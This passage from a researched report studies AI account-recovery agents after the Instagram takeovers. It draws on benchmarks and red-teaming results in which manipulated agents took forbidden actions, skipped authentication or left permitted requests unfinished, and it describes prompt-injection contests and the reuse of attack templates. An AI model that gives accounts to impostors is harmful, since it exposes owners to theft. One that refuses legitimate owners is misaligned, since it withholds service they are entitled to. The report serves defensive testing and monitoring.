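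After a wrong recovery, the most useful information for a linked site would be a warning that the provider had recently recovered the account. The ID token has no standard field for this, but the OpenID Foundation's standard for sharing security events, RISC (Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination), defines such a warning. One RISC event reports the start of a recovery process on an account, and another reports a change to the account's recovery details. The provider sends these events separately from the ID token, to sites that have arranged to receive them.

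The RISC event does not show whether the recovery succeeded or what proof the person gave. A site that reacted strongly to every event could burden owners who had done nothing, because anyone can begin a recovery on someone else's account. The provider could reduce this problem by adding its own detail to confirm when a recovery is complete. Sending the event to every linked site also reveals something about the person's life, so the provider should send it only to sites that have a use for it.

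A provider can also add its own field to the ID token with the date of the last recovery. A site then receives the date when it has to decide whether to admit someone, without needing a separate channel. The printing site could ignore a recovery from the day before, while the online shop could let the person in but withhold saved payment cards for a week. However, each site would have to write code for that provider's field, and sites that had not would treat the recovered account like any other.

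## Testing the agent and watching for takeovers

A linked site usually cannot detect that a provider has recovered an account for the wrong person, so the provider has to find its own mistakes. It can look for them by testing the agent before release and monitoring recoveries afterwards.

### What to test before release

Developers often test account recovery on their own accounts. Every request then comes from the rightful owner, so the agent passes even if it would give the account to anyone. According to Meta, the Instagram fault caused harm only when someone gave an address that did not belong to the account. Testers therefore need to try recovering accounts they do not own. A company can create test accounts, give the passwords, phones and mailboxes to one group of employees, and have another group try to recover the accounts. This puts no customer at risk, and any recovery by the second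 group is an error by the agent.

| What to test | What the tester does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Asks for someone else's account, persists after a refusal and comes back another day | The agent proposes nothing that the proof does not support |
| Tools | Calls each tool directly, without the model, naming another person's account or an unfamiliar address | The tool refuses |
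| Routes | Makes the same request through the agent, the web form, the app and the staff console | Every route refuses |

Testing only the conversation can miss a faulty tool, because a cautious model may never send the request that exposes the fault. To find the routes to the reset function, the tester should check which programs have called it in the past month, since the documentation may leave out an old program.

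An agent that refuses everyone would pass all these tests, so each test needs a counterpart in which a real owner with the right proof recovers the account. Testers should also repeat each conversation, because a model can respond differently the next time.

### How reliably agents follow support rules

The best-known test of customer service agents is τ-bench, launched in June 2024. Its original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

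Sierra, a company that builds AI agents, reports in *τ-Voice* that leading text agents complete about 85% of the tasks on the first attempt. The best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. *τ-Voice* (2026), a research paper on the same test, describes a problem that voice adds for account recovery, which is that an agent that mishears a name can fail to authenticate the right person. Sierra's 2026 update, *τ³-Bench*, added tasks that require searching large collections of company documents. On the banking version of these tasks, Sierra reported that the best model still had about 63 percentage points to gain, which implies a score of about 37%.

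These scores are approximate. *J-tau* (2026) points out that τ-bench still contains some tasks that are impossible to solve or have more than one right answer, and that its scoring overstates some models' performance. *Lost in Simulation* calls simulated customers unreliable stand-ins for human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared humans with simulated customers on the same 165 tasks and found that they behaved differently.

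Agents also skip required steps when a customer pushes, and an impostor can push too. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of 3,300 simulated calls about credit cards, the agent had to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. Agents handled 1 of 33 calls correctly when callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, and 13 of 33 when callers were only impatient.

A limit in the software held up much better. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice agents on a utility company's billing line. Tool code blocked all account access until the caller had given an account number, a full name and one further detail, and it locked verification after three failures. Agents respected this restriction on 99.0% of calls but made the right account changes on only 54.8%. The 99.0% includes calls in which the agent verified nobody and disclosed nothing, so it doesn't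 show how well the agents identified callers.

Of the 2,072 calls in which the simulated callers believed they had achieved their goal, 1,122 had failed. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an agent did the right thing, especially in account recovery, where the satisfied customer may be a thief.

### How well agents resist manipulation

τ-bench's simulated customers don't plan a deception. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, replaced them with an attacker that studied the company's policy and planned its approach. On the airline tasks, an agent using GPT-4o broke the rules in 42.5% of runs with the ordinary simulated customer and 70.0% with the planner. Given three attempts, the planner succeeded 83.8% of the time. In the retail tasks, the researchers added a simple rule that the agent must authenticate the customer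 before any sensitive action. Attackers got GPT-4o to break it in 6.7% of runs and a Qwen model in 46.7%. These models are old, but the comparison shows how far a test with cooperative customers can understate the risk.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the recent test closest to account recovery. It has 17 scenarios in a simulated shop, three of which concern recovery emails, recovery phone numbers and password resets. A language model plays a customer who wants something the shop's policy forbids. The customer has not seen the policy, adapts to the agent's replies and keeps trying. In some scenarios, once every approach has failed, the customer asks for something the policy allows. The agent fails if it takes a forbidden action or leaves a permitted request unfinished.

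| Model | All failures | Forbidden or unauthorised action | Permitted request left unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 6.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 36.0% | 12.4% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 48.4% | 24.8% | 23.5% |

The headline failure rates of 28% to 36% for the three strongest models therefore overstate the danger. In most of these failures, the agent resisted the manipulation but then did not finish the legitimate request, which would frustrate an owner but not help an impostor. Still, a rate of 6% would be far too high for a tool that can give away accounts. Fixed rules in front of the tools roughly halved the average rate of forbidden or unauthorised actions, from 17.3% to 8.4%.

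All three models failed every time in the scenario that combined a new recovery email with a password reset. This is hard to interpret because the published breakdown does not show how many of those failures were forbidden actions. Some forbidden actions in the benchmark are also fairly harmless. For example, the policy forbids sending a reset link to the address on file after the customer has said they can't read that mailbox, but the link would not help an impostor without access to the mailbox.

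When the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation, the average failure rate across the six models rose from 39.3% to 56.3%. Showing the agent the full policy again before the second request did not reduce the failure rate. Operators should therefore also test with impostors who begin with a harmless request.

In eight of the conversations, six of them in the recovery email scenario, a safety filter stopped the model that played the customer. When the researchers reran those eight with another model as the customer, the agent failed all of them. An operator that lets a model play the impostor should check which conversations are missing from the results, because they may be the most dangerous.

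### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these tests measures whether an agent can tell an owner from an impostor who has learned the owner's details. In the published *TACT-Bench* conversations, the agent finds a customer by name and postal code, and the customer is the real account holder asking for more than the rules allow. An agent could refuse every such request and still give an account to a stranger who knows the owner's name and postal code.

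*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing identity checks. In 93 retail tasks, the customer gives a genuine email address with somebody else's name, and the agent has to notice the mismatch before doing anything sensitive. After human checking, nine models scored between 12% and 73%. But an impostor who gives the correct name creates no mismatch, so a perfect score would show only that the agent catches impostors who get the name wrong.

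An agent can also recognise a manipulation attempt but still check identity badly. In one *Agents of Chaos* (2026) case, two agents correctly rejected a suspicious email, but they confirmed their judgement by asking the Discord account that the attacker might have taken over. A recovery agent would make the same mistake if it sent a confirmation code to a mailbox the intruder controlled.

The operator has to test this itself by giving testers some of the owner's proofs of identity. One tester might get access to only the mailbox, another to only the phone number, and a third to both. The operator can then check that each tester gets exactly as far as the recovery rules allow.

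### Why a low average failure rate is poor comfort

An average failure rate measures the risk from a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their policies. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. On a set of tests from the contest, a single attempt got the models to break 20% to 60% of the policies. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models.

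*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that tested attacks hidden in material an agent reads, such as emails and web pages. In about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers kept finding weaknesses in even the strongest models. Contestants could see the whole conversation in advance, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. However, they had only one turn, while someone talking to a recovery agent can respond to each refusal.

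If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of at least one takeover after 139 attempts and a 92% chance after 500. Limiting the attempts on each account helps a targeted owner, but it does little against an attacker who will take any account, because one attempt on each of 200 accounts still yields one takeover on average.

Attackers also share what works. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A low average success rate can therefore include one method that works almost every time, and once that method is public, people with no skill can use it. The Instagram method spread this way.

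Newer models can be much more resistant to attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the contest and found that 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. An operator should save every successful attack and rerun them all whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

### How many takeovers a small error rate allows

Suppose, using invented figures, that an identity provider receives 100,000 recovery requests a day. Impostors make 0.5% of them, or 500, and the agent wrongly accepts 2% of those, resulting in 10 takeovers a day. If each of those accounts can be used to sign in to five linked sites, up to 50 more accounts are exposed each day.

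Wrong recoveries make up only 0.01% of all requests, so rounding could easily hide them in a report on the agent's overall accuracy. Over 44 days, the length of the Instagram abuse, they would add up to 440 wrongly recovered accounts and as many as 2,200 linked accounts.

| Change to the example | Takeovers a day | Linked accounts exposed a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | up to 50 |
| Requests double to 200,000 | 20 | up to 100 |
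| Impostors make 5% of requests | 100 | up to 500 |
| The agent wrongly accepts 0.2% | 1 | up to 5 |
| Each account opens 40 linked sites | 10 | up to 400 |
| The agent wrongly accepts 92% | 460 | up to 2,300 |

The last row matches the average at Instagram, about 460 a day at Meta's upper limit. The other figures may not fit Instagram, because Meta has not published how many recovery requests it receives. But a few hundred hostile requests a day are enough to reach that average when a check is missing and nearly every request succeeds.

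The number of takeovers is found by multiplying several figures, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. The operator can lower the acceptance rate by asking for better proof, and can reduce the number of exposed sites by delaying sign-ins to them after a recovery. It has less control over the number of impostors, which will grow if they hear that a method works. If impostors made 5% of requests and the agent accepted half of those, there would be 2,500 takeovers a day, 250 times as many as at the start.

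Testing cannot show that the acceptance rate is low enough. If the agent rejects all 300 impostors in a test, its true acceptance rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. In the example, that would allow five takeovers a day. To rule out more than one a year, the operator would need about 550,000 tests with no impostor accepted, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested. This is a strong reason to rely on checks outside the model.

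### Signals of a takeover

Meta has not published how the Instagram takeovers were spread over the 44 days, so the daily average may be misleading. If half of them came in the last four days, there were about 250 a day for the first 40 days and about 2,500 a day after that. An alarm set at 400 a day would then not have gone off until day 41, but at a steady rate it would have gone off on the first day.

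A provider can look for more specific signals than the total:

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A reset goes to a recently added address | The address belongs to an intruder | The owner has just replaced a lost mailbox |
| An owner disputes a change | Somebody else made it | The owner forgot, or a relative made it |
| Requests surge for short or famous names | Thieves are choosing accounts they can sell | News of a hack has worried the owners |
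| Several accounts gain the same address or device | One person is collecting accounts | A family or an agency manages them |
| A password reset precedes a failed second-factor check | The person lacks the owner's phone | The owner has lost the phone too |
| A recovered account quickly enters many linked sites | An intruder is moving on | The owner is catching up after a lockout |

Failed second-factor checks might have exposed the Instagram abuse early. Resets on accounts with two-factor authentication would have produced a pattern of password changes with no login afterward. Meta has not said whether it monitored for this pattern.

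The most useful signal is a breach of a rule that should have no exceptions. At Instagram, the rule was that reset links go only to addresses on file. A separate program could check the address each link was sent to against the addresses on file the day before, and a single unexplained mismatch would justify an investigation. The program should not reuse the comparison code it monitors, because it would then miss mismatches caused by a bug in that code.

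Other signals produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches nine of the ten daily takeovers in the example but also flags 1% of the 99,500 honest requests. Staff would receive about 1,004 alerts, and fewer than one in 100 would be real. A single weak signal should therefore trigger a simple automatic response, such as a longer wait or a request for another proof, while staff can investigate clusters of related alerts.

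### Caps, decoys and the power to switch off

Caps limit the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed. The operator can cap how many addresses the agent's requests may add in an hour, how many accounts may gain the same address, and how many recoveries may go through for the accounts that open the most others. Requests above a cap should wait rather than fail. A patient attacker can stay just below a cap, and another can use it up to delay honest owners, so separate caps for different classes of account work better than one total. The cap on resets to an address that isn't on file should be zero.

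Decoy accounts are accounts that the provider creates and nobody uses. Almost any attempt to recover one is suspicious, although the owner of a real account may occasionally mistype a username. If thieves chose at random from 5,000 attractive usernames, of which 50 were decoys, each attempt would have a 1% chance of hitting a decoy. After 460 attempts, the chance of at least one alert would be about 99%. Decoys work less well against thieves who want a particular famous account. Decoys should contain no real data and have no linked sites.

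Outside reports can reveal takeovers that internal monitoring misses. They may arrive indirectly, as when people with hijacked Meta accounts turned to their state attorneys general. If an intruder has replaced the email address on an account, the owner may be unable to sign in or receive a notice, so the reporting form has to work for people who can do neither. A report should pause further changes to the account but not transfer control of it, because impostors would then use the form to take over accounts. The people who read the reports need a direct way to contact whoever can stop the agent.

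That person should be on duty at all hours and able to act without a manager's approval. The operator should also decide in advance when to stop the agent, because a team that has just launched one may be reluctant to switch it off. In the example, shutting the agent down completely would delay 99,500 legitimate requests a day to prevent 10 takeovers. Separate switches for adding addresses, removing second factors and sending resets would let the operator stop the dangerous action and leave the rest running. Each switch has to disable the tool itself, not just its button in the app, and testers should confirm this by trying every route again.

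### Who can check from outside

When Meta launched its assistant in March 2026, it said it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. Outsiders could not assess that claim without the tests and results. Public benchmarks don't let them assess it either, because they test a model with invented tools and records rather than the agent a company has deployed.

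Independent researchers can test a deployed agent if the company permits it and the account owners consent. One researcher owns the account, and another, who has no proof of ownership, asks to recover it. They cannot see the software's checks, but they can see where a reset link arrives. In a similar test of human help desks, researchers for *Domijn* (2026) phoned companies that register internet domain names to learn what information a caller needs to get into a customer's account. None of their attempts succeeded, but a determined impostor might do better, since the researchers were not trying to find the most persuasive story.

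Testers hired by the operator can go further, because the operator can show them its records and let them call the agent's tools directly. Their findings help outsiders only if the operator publishes them or shares them with the sites that rely on it for sign-in.

State breach notices are the main source of public information about the Instagram incident. Meta's filings gave the start and discovery dates, a cause, the kinds of data exposed and the number of people affected, a total the public might not otherwise know. This Week in Security noted that the filing in Maine arrived late on a Friday, and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* credits that newsletter with reporting it first.

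The notices did not include how many impostors the tool had refused, how many takeovers happened each day, or how long owners went without their accounts. Meta's count also excluded resets where a second factor kept the intruder out. A company could therefore have a serious fault in its agent but nothing to report if another control stopped the intruders.

Statements to investors may add little information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about such risks, rated Meta's disclosure after this incident "Revised, unspecific". A relying site that wants better information will probably have to ask for it in its contract with the provider, such as the number of impostor tests and wrong acceptances, the number of recoveries that owners later disputed, and how long it took to switch off the agent in the last drill.

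## Cutting off access after a takeover

Switching off a faulty recovery agent prevents new takeovers, but intruders who are already inside still have access. Returning each main account to its owner removes only some of these intruders, because every relying site keeps its own sessions, passwords and account links.

### What an intruder can leave behind

Suppose an impostor gets a provider account through a wrong recovery and uses it to enter the photo-printing site. Two hours later the owner regains the provider account and sets a new password. The impostor may still have several ways to use the printing site.

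| What remains | Why the new provider password does not remove it |
|---|---|
| An open session | The site set its own cookie and does not ask the provider again |
| A password set at the site | It works without the provider |
| A changed email address | The site sends its own password resets there |
| A second linked login | The site accepts it alongside the owner's |
| A new account in the owner's name | The owner does not know that it exists |

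In *Working together to improve user security*, Google called it a "critical shortcoming" of all single sign-on that an attacker who takes over a Google account can "gain and maintain access" to other apps.

In their 2018 study, Ghasemisharif and colleagues measured how hard it was for an owner to remove an intruder. At each of the 95 websites and apps, they tried the remedies available to an owner: signing out of Facebook or the service, changing either password, withdrawing the service's permission at Facebook, and ending its open sessions.

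Of the 95 services, 85 (89.5%) had no option for ending active sessions. At the other ten, an owner could lock the intruder out by changing the Facebook password and ending every session at both Facebook and the service. At 14 of the 85, some other remedy worked at least partly. At the other 71 (74.7% of all 95), the owner had no way to remove the intruder.

The researchers also found that an intruder could set up lasting access that no longer depended on the Facebook account at 22 of the 29 websites. Four of the websites did not notify the owner of the changes this involved. None of the 95 services alerted people to open sessions on other devices, so most owners would not have known there was any access to remove.

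These results assume a careful owner. When someone changed their Facebook password, the default option left an intruder signed in, but the researchers chose to sign out everywhere. However, they picked popular services by hand, and some of those have probably improved since.

*Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On* (Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, 2022) reports a larger test. A program signed in to websites through Facebook, withdrew each site's permission in the Facebook settings, and checked for ten days whether the site's old cookies still opened the account. It could reliably tell whether the cookies still worked at 470 sites. Only eight of these (1.7%) ended the session in response, and 318 (67%) still let the program in ten days later. Sixty others stopped accepting the cookies at about the same time, but only because the cookies had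 expired.

Short sessions would have limited the harm, but many sites did not use them. In a longer test without any withdrawal, almost half of the sites still accepted the cookies 40 days after login, and 179 still did after 70 days. The researchers repeated the withdrawal test and one other test by hand with Google and Apple logins, and 99% of the results matched those for Facebook.

Facebook already offered developers a software kit that could check whether a site's permission was still valid, and 41% of the 470 sites ran it. Running the kit made no visible difference to whether a site signed people out. A better way of notifying sites will therefore achieve little unless their developers also write code that acts on the notifications.

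Without such code, the owner has to visit every linked site. At ten minutes each, 40 sites would take almost seven hours, and the effort would have failed on most of the services in the 2018 study.

### Single sign-off

Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018 that they called single sign-off. It would extend OpenID Connect so that an owner could end all access in one go:

1. The owner, back in control of the provider account, starts the process there, sets a new password and passes the second-factor check if the account has one.
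2. The provider ends all of its own sessions with the account.
3. The provider looks up the sites that accepted the account for sign-in and withdraws their permissions.
4. It sends each of those sites a signed message containing the person's subject identifier.
5. Each site checks the signature, ends the person's sessions on every device and cancels its tokens.
6. The site keeps the account closed until the person signs in through the provider again, and then requires a new password if it uses passwords.
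7. A site that is also an identity provider sends the same message to its own relying sites.

The researchers left out options, such as ending only some sessions, because developers often misunderstand security features and people may choose badly in a crisis. They left building the system for later work.

The design has the provider skip any site whose ID token has already expired. But a site's session can outlast the ID token by weeks, so the provider would miss most of the sites that matter. It should instead notify at least every site that has accepted the account since the takeover. The design also fails to remove a second provider account that the intruder has linked. The researchers say sites should never allow such links.

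A bigger difficulty with a recovery agent is that single sign-off gives exclusive access to whoever holds the provider account, and after a wrong recovery that is the impostor. An impostor who started the process would sign the owner out of every linked site. The researchers considered this unlikely, because the process also signs out the attacker and the owner can then recover the provider account. That reasoning assumes that recovery works, and it fits a thief who wants to stay hidden better than a former partner who wants to cause harm. The provider should therefore require stronger proof for single sign-off than for an ordinary recovery, and should not let the agent start single sign-off alone.

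### Back-channel logout

The finished standard *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023) already does part of this work by defining how a provider's server can notify a relying site's server directly that someone has logged out. Older methods send the message through the person's browser and work only if the site's page is still active there. After a takeover the intruder controls the browser, so only the direct route is dependable. ISO/IEC adopted the same text under the same title (ISO/IEC, 2024).

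The site first registers a logout address with the provider, which keeps a list of the sites where each person is signed in. When the person logs out, the provider sends each site a logout token, which resembles an ID token and has the same kind of signature but is used to request that the site end access. The site checks the token's signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry time, and then ends the session it identifies. If the token identifies only the person, the site should end all of that person's sessions.

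A provider that uses this after a takeover should keep the list of visited sites on its own servers. Some providers keep it in a browser cookie, which would leave out any site the intruder entered from another computer. The provider should also cancel the refresh tokens that let a site obtain new access tokens while the person is away. Jones and Bradley advise against cancelling these tokens, which is sensible when somebody is only logging out for the night.

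Back-channel logout ends only sessions. It does not remove a password, email address or linked login that the intruder added at the site, and the site has no reason to look for one because it cannot distinguish a logout prompted by a hijacking from an ordinary one. Ghasemisharif and colleagues preferred their own simpler design but considered both approaches substantially correct.

### Shared Signals, RISC and CAEP

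The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets companies tell each other what has happened to an account. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*, the aim is to stop attackers from using an account at one provider to reach accounts at others, and to help providers restore accounts together.

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a relying site sets up a stream with the provider to receive signed events. The provider sends events as they happen, or the site collects them at intervals. Because real events may be rare, the site can request a test event to check that the stream still works. The framework leaves the companies to agree on what the site must do with an event.

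Two companion standards define the events. *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025) covers accounts. Besides the recovery warnings described earlier, RISC has events for a compromised password, an email address that now belongs to somebody else, and an account that the provider has disabled, with "hijacking" as one possible reason. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), or CAEP, covers sessions. It defines events for a session that has ended, a password or passkey that has been added, changed or removed, and a change in a person's risk level between low, medium and high. A relying site can also use CAEP to report a new session to the provider, which can then notice a login it did not expect.

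After a wrong recovery, a site that received all of these events would be warned first when the recovery started and again when the impostor set a new password. It would receive the hijacking event only after the provider discovered its mistake, which could be weeks later.

All three specifications became final on 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation. The foundation is still working on a profile of minimum features that would let products from different companies use CAEP together. It opened a public review in July 2026, but in September the working group agreed to revise the text and restart the review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The foundation's draft (2024) covered only ended sessions and changed credentials, so a supplier could follow it and still ignore a hijacking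 event.

Google's Cross-Account Protection sends events to sites that use its sign-in. Huawei runs a similar service and requires the user's permission before an app can receive events. SailPoint, which sells software for managing employees' access, can receive the CAEP events for ended sessions and changed credentials, according to its *Enhancement*. Signals can also go from sites to the identity provider. *Security Events*, the developer documentation for the US government's shared login service, login.gov, describes how partner sites can report that a user should change their password. A provider with a recovery agent could learn about wrong recoveries in the same way, from sites that notice the fraud first.

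### How Google's service works

To use the service described in Google's *Protect user accounts with Cross-Account Protection*, a relying site's developer switches it on, sets up an address to receive events and registers that address with Google. Each event contains little more than its type, its time and the person's subject identifier. If Google reports that it has disabled an account because of hijacking, or that it has ended all of a person's sessions, the site is supposed to end its own sessions with that person. Google also suggests temporarily refusing Google sign-in for a compromised account and no longer sending password resets to its Gmail address.

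The list of events does not include the RISC warnings that a recovery has started or that recovery details have changed. A site that relies on Google would therefore receive no warning at the moment of a wrong recovery unless Google also ended the person's sessions or locked the account.

Google built its service before the standards were final, and it still differs from them. Under RISC, new systems are now supposed to use CAEP's event for ended sessions, but Google lists the older RISC version. Scurtescu and colleagues also warn that Google uses an outdated name for one field, so a site that follows the standard exactly needs extra code to read Google's events.

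Google retries a failed delivery only a limited number of times, so a site that is offline for long may lose an event permanently. Google also keeps no events for a site that has paused its stream. Relying sites should use signals in addition to short sessions and repeated sign-in checks, which still work when a message is lost.

### What a relying site should do with a signal

The response should match the strength of the signal. In this table, the responses to ended sessions and to a disabled or restored account build on Google's guidance, and the rest are judgements.

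| Signal from the provider | What the relying site should do | Effect on an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| A recovery has started, or recovery details have changed | Hold payments and changes of contact details for a few days | A short delay for a few actions |
| Someone has changed a password or added a passkey | Ask for a new sign-in before the next sensitive action | One more sign-in |
| The provider has ended the person's sessions | End the site's sessions too | One more sign-in |
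| The provider has disabled the account for hijacking | End sessions, cancel tokens, refuse the provider's sign-in, stop resets to the affected mailbox, and freeze recent changes to logins and contact details | Possibly no access for a while |
| The provider has restored the account | Accept its sign-in again, and ask the owner to confirm logins, addresses and recent orders | A few minutes of checking |

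Google advises sites to offer another way to sign in while they block sign-in through the provider. The site has to make sure that this method was set up before the takeover, since the impostor may have set the password. A site that misses the event reporting that the account was restored could lock the owner out indefinitely, so the block should end after a fixed time or after a check by staff.

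### False alarms, forged alarms and privacy

A signal that really comes from the provider can still be wrong. In the earlier example, a detector caught nine of ten daily takeovers but also flagged 995 legitimate recoveries. If the provider sent a hijacking event to five linked sites for each flagged account, it would cause 4,975 wrongful sign-outs a day and 45 justified ones, and the sites would soon ignore the events. The provider should send the hijacking event only after an investigation or a credible report from the owner. For weaker suspicions, it could send CAEP's risk level.

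Attackers may also try to send false events, for example to sign someone out of many sites at once. The receiving site has to check the event's signature against the provider's published key and confirm that the provider issued the event for that site. Logout tokens should expire within two minutes. Events in the Shared Signals Framework have no expiry time, so the site should also store each event's unique code and ignore repeats. Otherwise someone could copy an old event and send it again.

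RISC recommends letting people opt out of sharing events, but a hijacker could do this to suppress the warnings. Scurtescu and colleagues therefore include an interim state in which the provider keeps sending events for a time after an opt-out request. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow the same delay when a site asks to stop receiving events about someone, in case an attacker made the request.

The framework tells other companies about a lockout or a hack, but it can also reveal who has an account. A site can ask to follow an email address, and an error would reveal that the person has no account at that provider. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow the provider to reply the same way whether or not the account exists. They also require the person's consent before a provider sends data that the person has not already agreed to share.

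Google's short events limit how much a site learns, but even the event type can be sensitive if, for example, the site belongs to an employer. If someone has opted out of RISC events, the provider can still end their sessions through back-channel logout without giving the site a reason.

### The order of response to a faulty agent

When an operator discovers that its agent has let in the wrong people, some steps undo others if taken in the wrong order. The table compares a workable order with the measures Meta reported to Nebraska in June 2026.

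| Step | Purpose | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Prevent more takeovers | Disabled the tool on the day of discovery |
| 2. Cancel outstanding reset links | Make links that intruders already hold useless | Cancelled all links from the faulty route that day |
| 3. End sessions | Remove intruders who are signed in | Required affected accounts to authenticate before any further access |
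| 4. Undo changed contact details | Send the next reset to the owner | Nothing |
| 5. Revoke tokens and links | Cut off connected apps and added logins | Nothing |
| 6. Tell relying sites | Let them end their own sessions | Nothing |
| 7. Tell owners through the old address | Let them check for damage | Planned notices, without specifying the address |

Software can carry out the first three steps for all affected accounts within minutes, before anyone knows which recoveries were wrong. Ending the sessions before disabling the links would let an intruder get back in with an unused link. Restoring the contact details while an intruder is still signed in would let them change the details again.

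Meta's third measure was a security checkpoint. If it required only a password, an intruder who had reset the password could have passed it. Meta told owners to choose new passwords and authenticate "through secure, verified channels", which suggests that the checkpoint required more, but Meta did not describe those channels.

The fourth step may be missing because the tool could only send reset links, as Meta maintains, and the agent therefore changed no addresses. But an intruder who signed in with a new password might then have changed the address in the account's settings, so the operator has to look for changes made after the takeover as well as during it. It should also look for new phone numbers, passkeys and devices, which owners often overlook.

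Reversing every change would hurt some honest owners. Someone who changed their address because they had lost the old mailbox would lose the account again if the operator restored that address. The operator can instead put both addresses on hold and ask for proof that was set up before the change, such as a backup code.

The fifth step is for the provider to cancel the access and refresh tokens it has issued since the wrong recovery, and to remove logins to connected accounts that someone added in that time. This stops apps from reading the owner's data at the provider. The 2022 test showed that it does not sign the intruder out of relying sites, so the provider also has to contact those sites.

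The provider can use its records to decide which sites to contact first. If an account has 40 linked sites and the provider issued ID tokens to three of them between the wrong recovery and the shutdown, those three should get the hijacking event at once. The other 37 can get an event that ends their sessions. A provider that also runs the owner's mailbox cannot narrow the list this way, because the intruder may have entered other sites through emailed password resets, without any ID token.

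Some sites will not be set up to receive the provider's signals. The provider can write to their security contacts. It can also give the owner a list of the sites that accepted a login during the takeover, with the login dates, so the owner has three sites to check by hand instead of 40.

Meta did not mention steps 4 to 6 in its letter, but it may have taken them. Companies write breach notices to meet legal requirements and seldom list every technical step. Meta could show how far the takeovers spread by publishing how many of the affected accounts were used to sign in to other services during the 44 days.

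Owners are notified last because they need a safe account to return to, but the notice should follow within hours. Meta's notification date was 19 days after the discovery. An intruder logged in to a shop or a travel site could have used that session the whole time.

The operator can reach owners at the old address only if it has kept that address. Google sends codes to old recovery details for up to seven days, but a fault like Instagram's, which lasted 44 days by Meta's dates, would outlast that period. The operator should store replaced addresses for several months, in a record that the agent cannot edit, and send the notice to both the old and the new address. If people at both addresses claim the account, the operator should keep it closed until one of them supplies proof that predates the change.
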